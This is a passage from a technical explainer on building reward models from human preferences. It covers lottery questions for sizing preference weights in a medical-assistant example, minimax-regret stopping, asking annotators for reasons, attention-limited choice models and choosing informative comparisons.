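| Accurate, uncertainty stated | 4 | 5 − 1 | 4 + 0 |
| Inaccurate, uncertainty stated | 2 | 0 + 2 | 0 + 2 |
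| Inaccurate, no uncertainty stated | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Accuracy is therefore worth 5 points in replies that state no uncertainty and 2 points in replies that state some, so a question about its value has to specify which kind of reply is meant. Boutilier and colleagues give a quicker check, which compares a parent's smallest gap with the sum of its children's largest gaps. This shortcut is safe only if the worst entry in every row is zero, as in the last column, where the check passes because 4 exceeds 2. With entries like those in the third column, it would accept a value of 2.5 for accuracy, although consistency requires 3.

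The condition is linear in the sizes, so it narrows them down before anyone supplies a number. If $a$ is the penalty for needless uncertainty and $b$ is the gain from admitting uncertainty, both as fractions of the value of accuracy, then $a + b$ can't exceed 1. This excludes half of the pairs of values between 0 and 1, about as much as one more yes/no answer would.

Comparing two replies also becomes easy, because a computer only has to add up the entries for each one, whereas a CP-net can require a long search for a chain of improvements. Finding the best reply still takes a single pass through the network.

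### Measuring the sizes with lotteries

The medical network has seven sizes, one for each statement. The unit is arbitrary, which leaves six ratios to find, but comparisons between individual replies can't determine them. If the uncertainty sizes are 1 and 2, any value of accuracy above 3 ranks the four combinations of accuracy and uncertainty in the same order, so the clinician would give the same answers whether accuracy was worth 4 points or 400. Comparisons that involve other attributes can narrow the range, but yes/no attributes allow only a finite number of rankings, so infinitely many ratios fit any set of answers.

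One way around this is to ask how much of a numerical attribute would make up for an inaccuracy, provided the attribute's value is known at each level. The willingness-to-pay questions described earlier do this with money. How often people choose one reply over another also gives some information about sizes, but estimating that frequency takes many repetitions. Another option is to use lotteries, which require neither a numerical attribute nor repetition.

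Suppose the developer wants to know how much admitting uncertainty helps an inaccurate reply. The clinician chooses between two assistants. One always gives an inaccurate reply that admits its uncertainty, worth 2 points. The other never states any uncertainty and gives an accurate reply with probability $p$, so it averages $5p$. She is indifferent at $p = 0.4$, which is the ratio the developer is looking for, but she never has to name that number. Three yes/no questions get close to it:

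1. At $p = 1/2$ the second assistant averages 2.5, so she chooses it. The ratio is below 1/2.
2. At $p = 1/4$ it averages 1.25, so she chooses the first. The ratio is above 1/4.
3. At $p = 3/8$ it averages 1.875, and she again chooses the first. The ratio is between 3/8 and 1/2.

If accuracy has the largest gap, every ratio lies between 0 and 1, and three answers place each one in an interval an eighth wide. With some plausible values for the other sizes, the result is:

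| Preference | Size | Ratio to accuracy | After three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate is better (no uncertainty stated) | 5 | 1 | The unit |
| Uncertainty is worse in an accurate reply | 1 | 0.2 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| Uncertainty is better in an inaccurate reply | 2 | 0.4 | 3/8 to 1/2 |
| Urging a visit is better in an emergency | 4 | 0.8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| Urging a visit is worse for a cold | 1 | 0.2 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
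| Short is better in an emergency | 3 | 0.6 | 1/2 to 5/8 |
| Short is worse for a cold | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 to 1/8 |

The two uncertainty ratios add up to at most 3/4, so the numbers are consistent with the clinician's statements for any true values within the intervals. The smallest size is the least certain in relative terms, since its ratio could be anything from 0 to 1/8.

The question about uncertainty didn't mention length or urging a visit. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that a question can omit such attributes in a generalized additive model, because they can't change the answer once the attributes that share a group with the ones in question have fixed values. This keeps most questions within the five or six attributes that, they say, people can consider at once. Only the questions that put the groups on a common scale have to describe complete outcomes, and there are at most two of these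 per group if people can name the exact break-even probability. For the medical assistant, these are the questions that measure urging and brevity against accuracy.

Seven statements and 18 lottery answers make 25. Finding just the order of the replies in both contexts took at least 90 comparisons, so this looks like a large saving, but a fair count includes some other answers:

| What the count includes | Answers |
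|---|---|
| Seven statements and three lottery questions for each of six ratios | 25 |
| Four answers about which attributes depend on which | 29 |
| Four comparisons to confirm that accuracy has the largest gap | 33 |
| One check for each of the seven pairs assumed not to interact | 40 |
| A fourth lottery question for each ratio | 46 |

The four comparisons cover urging and brevity in each context. The statements already imply that the uncertainty gaps are smaller than accuracy's. The 46 answers measure each ratio to within a sixteenth of accuracy's value. Without assumed structure, the closest equivalent is the interval scale across both contexts described earlier, which takes about 161 answers. The saving is still more than two thirds, but it depends on the seven pairs passing their checks.

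### Interactions that nobody listed

Suppose that, in an emergency, being short adds 3 points to an accurate reply but only 0.5 to an inaccurate one, because making a wrong answer quicker to read helps very little. Short is better in both cases, so the two-background checks from the previous section detect no problem. But the model has only one number for brevity in an emergency, and that number depends on which replies the developer happened to ask about.

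If the question was about inaccurate replies, brevity gets 0.5 points. With $\beta = 1$, an assistant that initially gives short and long accurate replies equally often will then give the short one 62% of the time instead of 95%. If the question was about accurate replies, brevity gets 3 points even when the reply is inaccurate. A short, inaccurate reply that states its uncertainty then scores 5, and a long, accurate reply that does so scores 4. The clinician values them at 2.5 and 4, so training would favour the reply the clinician values less.

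The developer can detect an interaction between brevity and accuracy with one lottery question. The clinician chooses between two gambles with even odds. The first yields either a short, accurate reply or a long, inaccurate one, and the second yields either a long, accurate reply or a short, inaccurate one. If the effects of brevity and accuracy add up, she should be indifferent. Here the first gamble has an average value of 4 and the second 2.75, so she prefers the first. The developer then gives brevity separate effect sizes for accurate and inaccurate replies.

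The medical model probably fails one of these checks because it assumes that accuracy is worth the same in both contexts. If the developer asks the clinician which reply she would rather have be inaccurate, the one about chest pain or the one about a cold, she will surely choose the cold. Accuracy and uncertainty then need separate sizes in each context, which makes ten sizes and nine ratios, and requires 27 lottery answers instead of 18.

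There is a cheaper possibility if an emergency multiplies all the accuracy and uncertainty gaps by the same factor. The clinician's choices between lotteries over accuracy and uncertainty would then be the same in both contexts. Bacchus and Grove discuss this property under the name utility independence, and prove that it holds exactly when the reward has the form

$$u = f(\text{rest}) + g(\text{rest})\, h(X)$$

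with $g$ always positive. Here $X$ is accuracy and uncertainty together, and $g$ is the multiplier. Only one number has to be added, so seven ratios and 21 lottery answers would be enough.

### Stopping when the remaining doubt no longer matters

A developer choosing only between a few finished assistants may not need all the ratios. Suppose two assistants differ only in accuracy and in whether they state uncertainty. The cautious one is always accurate but always states uncertainty, while the confident one never does but is accurate only 85% of the time. If stating needless uncertainty lowers the reward by $c$ points, the cautious assistant averages $5 - c$ and the confident one 4.25. The table shows how much reward the developer could lose by choosing each assistant as lottery answers narrow down $c$, whose true value is 1.

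| Answers so far | Possible values of $c$ | Worst-case loss, cautious | Worst-case loss, confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.63 to 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.94 to 1.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

In decision theory, regret is the loss from not having chosen the best option, and the minimax-regret choice is the option with the smallest worst-case regret. After three answers, that choice is the confident assistant, which can be at most 0.13 points worse than the cautious one. A developer can stop there if that loss is acceptable, and otherwise will need a fourth answer.

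Boutilier and colleagues combine this stopping rule with a way of choosing questions. Because both the rewards and the consistency conditions are linear in the weights, a computer can find the worst-case loss by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints. It then picks the question whose least helpful answer would reduce that loss the most. In this example the best question is whether $c$ is greater than 0.75, which amounts to asking the clinician which of the two assistants she prefers. Either answer is enough to decide between them, so she gives one answer instead of four.

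The method looks only one question ahead, as they acknowledge, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with later ones. For example, the first answer in the table leaves the smaller of the two worst-case losses unchanged at 0.75. The procedure also stops if no question is worth the effort of answering.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2007) tested a version of this on the rental cars. Fewer than 40 questions reduced the worst-case loss from 0.30 to 0.05, although the model has 378 numbers. Comparisons without lotteries helped for about the first ten questions and then fell behind. Only strategies that included some questions about complete cars brought the loss to zero. The 20 simulated users were drawn at random from the model and answered without error, so these results show what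 is possible if the model is right and people make no mistakes.

The rule for stopping early is better suited to choosing between two finished models, or among a few candidate replies, than to training. Reinforcement learning searches an enormous range of possible assistants, and some of them will exploit any weight that the developer left vague.

### Can people answer lottery questions?

Neither the 2005 nor the 2007 test involved real people. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to find local lottery questions "relatively unproblematic", but they didn't test this. Braziunas and Boutilier leave the effects of wording and question order to future experiments.

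Psychologists have found that people's answers to such questions can be systematically inconsistent, seemingly because people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a person with a consistent utility function would choose the same sum both times. Preferring the certain 3,000 implies that 3,000 is worth more than 0.8 times as much as 4,000, while preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 implies that it is worth less.

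This would bias the medical reward and teach the assistant to hedge too much. In the questions about uncertainty, the sure option is always the reply that states its uncertainty. A clinician who overvalues the sure option will therefore appear to mind needless uncertainty less, and to value admissions of uncertainty in wrong answers more, than she really does.

One remedy is to make both options uncertain. Instead of a guaranteed admission of uncertainty, the developer can offer a 50% chance of one and a 50% chance of an inaccurate, unhedged reply. The break-even probability for the accurate reply should then fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and a different result would reveal the bias. It probably also helps to describe the options as what two assistants would do for 100 patients, since clinicians are used to thinking about risks that way.

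Random errors also increase the number of answers needed. The lottery procedure homes in on the break-even point, so each question is closer to that point than a typical comparison. People are less consistent about such close choices, as the small retest described earlier found. If a quarter of the lottery answers are wrong, all three answers for a ratio are right only 42% of the time. By the same calculation as for rankings, the six ratios would then take at least 95 answers instead of 18. The structure would still save answers, because the number of comparisons needed without it would rise from 90 to about 470.

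A single ordinary comparison can reveal a problem with the sizes in the table of seven preferences. These sizes imply that, in an emergency, a short, inaccurate reply is better than a long, accurate one when both express uncertainty. If the clinician sees this pair and disagrees, either a lottery answer was wrong or an interaction is missing.

### Training on the result

To compute a reply's reward, a developer has a grader score the reply on each attribute, then looks up the number for each score and adds the numbers. Stronger training requires more precise numbers. Taking the midpoint of an interval one eighth of accuracy's value wide can be wrong by up to a sixteenth of that value, or about 0.3 points. With $\beta = 1$, this error changes the odds between two replies by a factor of at most 1.4, which is tolerable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor can reach 23, so strong training requires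 more questions.

The work on UCP-networks and generalized additive models described here predates chatbots, and none of it trained a language model. Its test cases were rental cars and apartments, whose attributes come from a database. OpenAI's rule-based reward, described earlier, suggests that a language model can learn from a reward built from stated preferences. But OpenAI's researchers never asked anyone how large each preference was, so their work isn't evidence that sizes obtained from lottery questions would be good enough.

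A more cautious use of the numbers is as a starting point that comparisons then correct. The developer fits the weights $w$ to comparisons as usual, but adds a penalty for moving away from the elicited weights $w_0$:

$$\sum \log \sigma\big(w \cdot (a_{\text{chosen}} - a_{\text{rejected}})\big) \;-\; \sum_k \frac{(w_k - w_{0,k})^2}{2 s_k^2}$$

Here $a$ is a reply's list of features, with a separate feature for each row of each table, and $s_k$ is the developer's uncertainty about weight $k$. The developer must first convert the elicited points to the Bradley-Terry scale. A gap of 5 on that scale means people choose the accurate reply 99.3% of the time. If they choose it only 90% of the time, the gap should be 2.2, so the developer multiplies all the weights by 0.44.

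The penalty can be very strong. If the points needed no conversion, an interval an eighth wide would correspond to an $s_k$ of about 0.18. Estimating a weight that precisely from evenly matched comparisons would take about 120 of them. Three correct lottery answers can therefore save more than a hundred comparisons, but if the answers are wrong, it may take that many to correct the error. It seems wise to set $s_k$ several times larger than the intervals suggest, at least until the lottery answers have passed some checks. The developer can also include suspected interactions with a starting value of zero, so that comparisons can reveal them. Otherwise the fit will distort the existing weights to compensate for the missing terms.

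## Asking for reasons along with comparisons

A developer who starts from elicited weights still needs comparisons to correct them, and each comparison provides at most one bit of information. The developer also can't tell from a comparison which difference between the two options determined the choice. The person who chose usually knows, or thinks she does, so the developer can ask her.

Suppose the owner of a household robot watches two recordings of it carrying a cup across the kitchen. In recording A, the robot stays further from the table and finishes sooner than in recording B. The owner prefers A. Her choice fits a reward that depends only on distance from the table, only on speed, or on any mixture of the two. If she adds "because it kept its distance from the table", rewards that give distance a large weight become more plausible.

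Let $\Delta_k = w_k\,[a_k(A) - a_k(B)]$ be the amount that attribute $k$ contributes to the gap in reward between the two recordings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the choice alone is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \Delta_j\Big)$$

To use the reason as well, the developer has to assume something about how people pick the attribute they mention. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulate people who tend to name whatever contributed most. Multiplying their formula for the reason by the probability of the choice gives

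$$P(A \succ B \text{ and names } k) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \Delta_j\Big)\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta_j}}$$

Suppose the owner is either cautious or hurried, and that recording A is one unit better than B on both attributes:

| | Cautious owner | Hurried owner |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of distance | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight of speed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Prefers A to B | 92% | 92% |
| Names distance after choosing A | 82% | 18% |
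| Prefers a slow run that stays clear of the table to a fast one that doesn't | 82% | 18% |

If both kinds of owner are equally likely beforehand, the choice leaves the probability of a cautious owner at 50%, and the reason raises it to 82%. As the last row shows, the developer would have learned just as much from one more comparison, provided it set the two attributes against each other. Reasons are most useful when the developer can't arrange such a comparison, for example when the recordings already exist and nearly all the fast runs stayed clear of the table. They also help when there are many attributes, since naming one of four conveys up to two bits and naming one of ten conveys up to 3.3.

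### Asking about single attributes

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) supplemented comparisons with questions about attributes. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of adding information to comparisons in a game about picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has six attributes, such as colour and smell, each with three possible values, and its reward is a weighted sum over the attributes.

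One way to collect reasons is to ask about every attribute. After choosing the better of two mushrooms, the person also says which of the two colours she prefers, which smell, and so on. The reward model learns to predict the choices and the answers about attributes, with equal weight on each. The person makes seven judgements per pair instead of one.

The other way is to let the person describe what mattered and treat every attribute she leaves out as irrelevant. Peng and colleagues call this pragmatic because it relies on people mentioning what a listener needs to know. A computer can then swap the values of the unmentioned attributes between the two mushrooms and assume her preference stays the same. If she names only colour, swapping different combinations of the other five attributes gives up to 31 new pairs from a single answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping an attribute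 such as toxicity between two text replies is difficult, but if the reward depends only on attribute scores, swapping the scores is enough.

However, the inference assumes a lot. The previous section valued accuracy at 5 points in an emergency, urging a visit to the doctor at 4 and brevity at 3. Suppose the clinician compares an accurate, short reply that urges a visit with an inaccurate, long one that doesn't, and neither states any uncertainty. She prefers the accurate reply "because it is accurate". Swapping the two attributes she didn't mention produces three new pairs:

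| Accurate reply | Inaccurate reply | Points | Copied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, urges a visit | Short, doesn't urge | 9 against 3 | Right |
| Short, doesn't urge | Long, urges a visit | 8 against 4 | Right |
| Long, doesn't urge | Short, urges a visit | 5 against 7 | Wrong |

Accuracy was her main reason, but it doesn't outweigh the other two attributes combined. Peng and colleagues chose a cautious version of the method, which swaps only values that occur in the pair, but this error arises there too.

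In simulations with error-free answers, combining both methods learned an accurate reward from the fewest pairs, and bare comparisons needed the most. The advantage was largest when few attributes mattered, which makes sense because an unmentioned attribute was then usually one that didn't matter. A flight-booking test used descriptions written by real people, and the language model GPT-4 converted these into lists of relevant attributes. The combination again did better than bare comparisons on average over 20 reward functions.

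Peng and colleagues also had 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, judge 30 pairs of mushrooms each. The rewards learned from their answers followed the same pattern as in the simulations. But the researchers gave participants reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, rather than asking for their own tastes, so the study shows only that people can report reasons that are written down in front of them.

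The people who answered questions about every attribute took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found it harder to describe their preferences. Those who also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer, which is surprising because they had more to do. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The saving also looks larger than it is, because the results count pairs of mushrooms, not answers. Asking about each attribute raises the number of answers for thirty pairs from 30 to 210. Six attributes with three values each allow only 18 different questions about values, so for a reward of this form a developer could ask each question once. The answers would be unconditional preference statements of the kind described earlier.

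### Reasons as a remedy for coincidences

Hwang and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers a large red box to a small blue one in every comparison. A reward model can fit all her answers by attending only to colour, and it will then prefer a small red box to a large blue one, even if she was choosing by size. More comparisons of the same kind can't correct this, just as they couldn't correct the problem with the simulated car that had only ever driven straight ahead to its goal.

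The robots in this study have no list of attribute scores for a reason to refer to. Instead, a neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a language model turns the stated reason into a list $\psi$ of the same length. The part of the recording that lies along the reason is

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Training pushes the reward from the part along the reason to predict the choice by itself, and the reward from the remainder to be nearly equal for both recordings. A looser version only pushes the part along the reason to differ more than the remainder does, which suits cases where the recordings differ in several ways.

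In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers generated 1,000 comparisons per task, each with the cube's larger size as the stated reason, and tested the reward models on pairs with the colours swapped. The table gives the average accuracy across tasks. The middle column shows a simpler method, adapted from Peng and colleagues, in which the model also learns to score recordings on the stated reason.

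| Input and number of tasks trained together | Comparisons only | Reason as an additional exercise | Reward split along the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, 2 tasks | 71% | 71% | 88% |
| Measurements, 4 tasks | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Images, 2 tasks | 42% | 55% | 85% |
| Images, 4 tasks | 71% | 89% | 99% |

Splitting the reward worked best in every row, but with measurements and four tasks it scored only two points higher than comparisons without reasons. The variety of tasks had probably already weakened the link between colour and size. The reasons helped a great deal with images, which make colour much harder to ignore.

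Not every comparison needs a reason. When Hwang and colleagues kept only a quarter of the reasons, accuracy on the picking task fell from 82% to 78%, still well above the 54% of an ordinary reward model. This is encouraging, but all the reasons in the main test had the same content, that size matters and colour doesn't, so the developer could have learned as much from a single statement as from thousands of reasons.

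A second test used varied reasons, drawn from the formula above, with 2,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. On a fourth task that the reward model was not trained on, accuracy rose from 55% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A computer produced all the choices and reasons in both tests, so they don't show how well people's own explanations would work.

### Letting people name their own criteria

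In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), human annotators watched two videos of a robot side by side and said which was better on each of several criteria, such as speed or carefulness. The researchers fixed the criteria for three of the four real-robot tasks. For the fourth, moving toast from a tray to a plate, annotators wrote their own. They made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos and used 41 different labels.

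Letting annotators choose their own criteria partly solves the problem of missing attributes. An annotator can object that the robot picked up the toast with its gripper even if nobody had thought of hygiene. Similarly, a clinician explaining her choice in her own words may call a reply frightening even if tone isn't on the list.

The reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion, and scores the video on that criterion. Torne and colleagues compared this with models trained on a single overall preference, using either the same number of pairs or roughly the same number of judgements. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 attempts per method on each task.

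| Task | Several criteria | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Plate the toast | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% |

The cube task favours separate criteria by design, because the choice of bowl was a criterion and a single overall score can't represent a request that changes. For the shorts, the researchers collected only 1,336 overall preferences, against about 2,390 judgements on separate criteria, because matching the number would have cost too much. Even so, the gains on the toast and table tasks are substantial. In a simulated task of rearranging objects, separate criteria beat the larger set of overall preferences by only 84% to 79%, well within the margin of error.

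These results also don't show that the judgements determine a single reward. The robot's controller received a separate score for each criterion, so nobody had to decide how much carefulness to trade for speed. When the researchers averaged the scores and trained the controller by a different method, the robot succeeded at the rearranging task only 18% of the time, though the change in training method may explain the low rate. A developer who needs a single reward still has to find the weight of each criterion, using overall comparisons or lotteries.

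Annotators gave judgements about 1.85 times as fast when they made several per pair, because they only had to watch the videos once. Five judgements on one pair therefore took about 2.7 times as long as a single overall preference, and each additional judgement took a little over 40% as long as the first. If giving a reason takes as long as one of these additional judgements, annotators could make about 70 comparisons with one reason each in the time needed for 100 comparisons without reasons. The time saving may be smaller for short text replies, because reading them takes less time than watching a robot fold shorts.

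*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) also used human judgements but reported a less favourable result. Annotators compared 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and ticked reasons for their choices from a list that included safe clearance and a shorter path. A small neural network learned to predict both the choices and the ticked reasons. The researchers added the network's reward, multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2, to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal, and trained a driving policy on the sum.

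They also tried penalizing large or abruptly changing rewards, which requires no human answers. Three annotators then compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| What the reward model learned from | Successful drives (0.1 / 0.2) | Annotators' preference rate (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
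| Choices, with the penalty | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Collecting reasons along with choices worked better than collecting choices alone, but the penalty did at least as well and required no extra work from annotators. With the penalty, adding reasons raised the success rate at one setting and lowered it at the other. It therefore seems sensible to tune an ordinary reward model properly before asking annotators for reasons.

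The design may also explain why the benefit was modest, because the network can predict the ticks correctly and still calculate the reward from something else. The same weakness probably explains why the additional exercise in Hwang and colleagues' tests often helped little.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

None of these experiments checked whether people's explanations matched what drove their choices. Hwang and colleagues mention unreliable reasons as a limitation. People may give the reason that sounds best. Suppose the hurried owner feels that she ought to care about safety, and half the time names distance regardless of what decided her choice. She would then name distance 59% of the time instead of 18%.

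A developer who takes her reasons at face value will become confident in the wrong answer. After 20 pairs like A and B, the developer would typically put the odds that she is cautious at about 240 to 1. The developer would then need about six comparisons of speed against distance just to bring the odds back to even.

The developer can allow for this by assuming that a share $h$ of the reasons are habitual:

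$$P(\text{names } k) = (1-h)\,\frac{e^{\Delta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta_j}} + h\,q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is how often people name attribute $k$ out of habit. If the developer knows that half of the reasons are habitual and that the habitual reason is always "distance", hearing that reason raises the probability that the owner is cautious from 50% to only 61%.

Estimating $h$ requires extra comparisons between an option that is better on the attribute the person named and an option that is better on one she didn't name. In 60 such comparisons, she should choose the option that is better on the named attribute about 45 times if her reasons are honest and a quarter of her answers are wrong, but only about 30 times if her reasons are unrelated to what matters more to her.

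People can also leave something out because they never noticed it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a change to the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of a choice become

$$\ell = \eta + m\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward that the person would find after careful thought, $m$ is the attention that this comparison receives, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. A gap of 0.2 with full attention ($m=1$) and a gap of 2 with a tenth of the attention both produce a 55% preference. The two replies may be nearly equal, or one may contain a serious error that is hard to spot. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the reward, the attention and the default, however many a developer collects.

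Differences in attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true rewards of three replies are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C have the same layout, so C's missing step is obvious and 88% of people prefer B to C. A has a different layout, which makes it harder to compare with the others, so only 60% prefer A to B and only 60% prefer A to C. The majority is right about each pair, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B when C is set at 0, so the assistant would learn to prefer B to A.

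Inattention also raises the number of answers needed, because the information in an answer falls with the square of $m$. By Xing's bound, when the gap between two replies is 1, finding the better one with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 answers at full attention and at least 325 at a tenth of full attention.

The evidence from real choices is more modest. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. If attention varies between comparisons, the votes should contain more circular patterns than expected by chance. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but using the best single set of scores lost only about 0.003 bits per vote. Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts can also create circular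 patterns.

In another dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference in closeness varied sixfold. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave 0.035 bits. That is still very little, but recording response times requires no additional judgements.

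Xing's model has one level of attention per comparison, but a person's stated reason depends on which attributes they noticed. The same logic applies to each attribute. If an attribute has a weight of 2 but judges notice it in only 30% of comparisons, they choose the better option about 61% of the time when the options differ only in that attribute, and the fitted weight is about 0.47.

Treating silence as indifference makes this worse. Suppose a clinician prefers a reply because it is clear and doesn't notice that it recommends the wrong dose. The computer would generate pairs that teach the reward model to ignore doses. A developer should therefore draw conclusions from silence only about attributes that nobody could miss, such as length. Asking the clinician directly whether the dose is right is safer, and it also makes them check. Skywork's annotators produced better labels with search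 engines and written criteria, which suggests that this kind of help works.

### Choosing the question and combining the answers

Asking only for a choice is enough when the developer has written a pair that differs in a single attribute, because that attribute must be the reason for the choice. It is also better when people judge by feel, as they may with tone, because they could invent a reason if asked to explain.

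Asking for a reason is worth the extra time when replies differ in several ways, as sampled replies nearly always do. It is also worthwhile early in the process, when the list of attributes may still have gaps. Once the same reasons keep coming up, the developer can ask the clinician to combine them into a general statement. Given Hwang and colleagues' result, asking for a reason in one out of four comparisons seems a reasonable start. The next section covers how to choose which comparisons to ask about.

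Ratings can put different prompts on a common scale, which comparisons within a prompt can't do. A clinician who rates replies about an emergency and about a cold on the same scale provides the missing link, as long as she applies the same standard to both. The usual model assumes that she gives rating $k$ when the reward plus some random error falls between two cut-off points:

$$P(\text{rating } k) = \sigma(c_k - r) - \sigma(c_{k-1} - r)$$

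With three levels and cut-offs at −1 and 1, a reply with a reward of 2 gets the top rating 73% of the time, the middle one 22% and the lowest 5%. Ratings don't distinguish between replies at the same level, so comparisons are better for choosing between two good replies.

A developer who has collected several kinds of answers can treat them all as evidence about the same reward $R$. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, do this by multiplying the probabilities:

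$$P(R \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(R)\prod_m P(\text{answers of type } m \mid R)$$

In the robot example, if the owner's reason names distance, the odds that she is cautious rise by a factor of about 4.5. If she also prefers the slow, careful run to the fast one, they rise by the same factor again, to about 20 to 1. The formulas determine how many comparisons a reason is worth, so the developer doesn't have to decide that, but the error rates used in them must be realistic.

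Baur and colleagues combined comparisons and ratings with demonstrations of the right behaviour and interruptions by a supervisor who sees bad behaviour. A neural network estimates the reward and how uncertain that estimate is. The study didn't include reasons, but its method works with any answer whose probability the developer can write down, so the formula for reasons would fit.

They tested the method with simulated feedback on six small control tasks. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 100 matches training on the true reward. With all four types of feedback together, the scores ranged from 93.5 to 100. On four of the tasks, they also tried averaging separately trained reward models, which scored between 47 and 94. Using more types of feedback didn't always help, since demonstrations alone scored 115.7 in a lunar-landing task where all four types together scored 93.5.

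The combined models had also received more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of answers, combinations of feedback types matched or beat the best single type on the three continuous-control tasks, but on the three grid tasks a single informative type often did better. Combining types therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of judgements needed.

Combining types of feedback does offer some protection against errors. The researchers made one type of feedback less reliable than the model assumed and repeated the test on the grid tasks. On the two tasks with detailed results, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty type was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was demonstrations.

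This protection depends on the errors being independent, as they were in the simulated feedback. If a clinician misses a wrong dose, her choice, reason and rating will all reflect the mistake, and the formula will count it three times. Asking a pharmacist one question about the dose would probably help more than asking the same clinician for a third kind of answer.

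## Choosing which comparisons to ask

A developer learns little from a clinician's answer if it was predictable. Active querying means choosing each question by how much the developer expects to learn from the answer. It works as a loop:

1. Keep a set of candidate rewards, each with a probability based on the answers so far.
2. For every question that could come next, work out how each candidate predicts the answer, and score the question by how much those predictions disagree.
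3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Raise the probability of the candidates that predicted the answer, lower the others, and start again.

The binary searches in earlier sections followed the same pattern but assumed error-free answers. When people make mistakes, the usual score is the expected information gain, which Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use to choose questions for a robot. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely candidates, and candidate $m$ gives the first reply a probability $p_m$ of winning. The gain in bits is

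$$\text{gain} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first term is the developer's current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the developer knew the true weights, because people don't always answer the same way. The difference is how much the developer can expect to learn about the weights from the answer.

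For example, suppose the developer has narrowed a clinician's weights for emergencies to two equally likely candidates. One gives accuracy 3 points and brevity 1, and the other gives accuracy 1 and brevity 3.

| Comparison | First reply wins if accuracy is worth 3 | First reply wins if brevity is worth 3 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and short, or inaccurate and long | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
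| Two wordings of the same accurate, short reply | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Short or long, both accurate | 73% | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| Accurate and long, or inaccurate and short | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

The first question isn't worth asking because both candidates predict the same answer. The second isn't either, because its answer is a coin toss whichever candidate is right. The last question makes the clinician choose between the two attributes. If she picks the accurate, long reply, the probability that accuracy is worth 3 rises from 50% to 88%. Asking her the same question again would then have an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, so a question about some other weight may be better.

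Shen and colleagues describe two simpler rules. One is to choose the pair with the largest predicted difference in reward, which here is the useless first question. The other is to choose the question whose answer is hardest to predict, but this doesn't distinguish the second question from the fourth, because the average prediction for both is 50%.

### Planning several questions together

Scoring questions one at a time ignores how they work together. If the reward is a weighted sum, a developer can score a whole set of questions with the Fisher information matrix, which for the Bradley-Terry model is

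$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}$$

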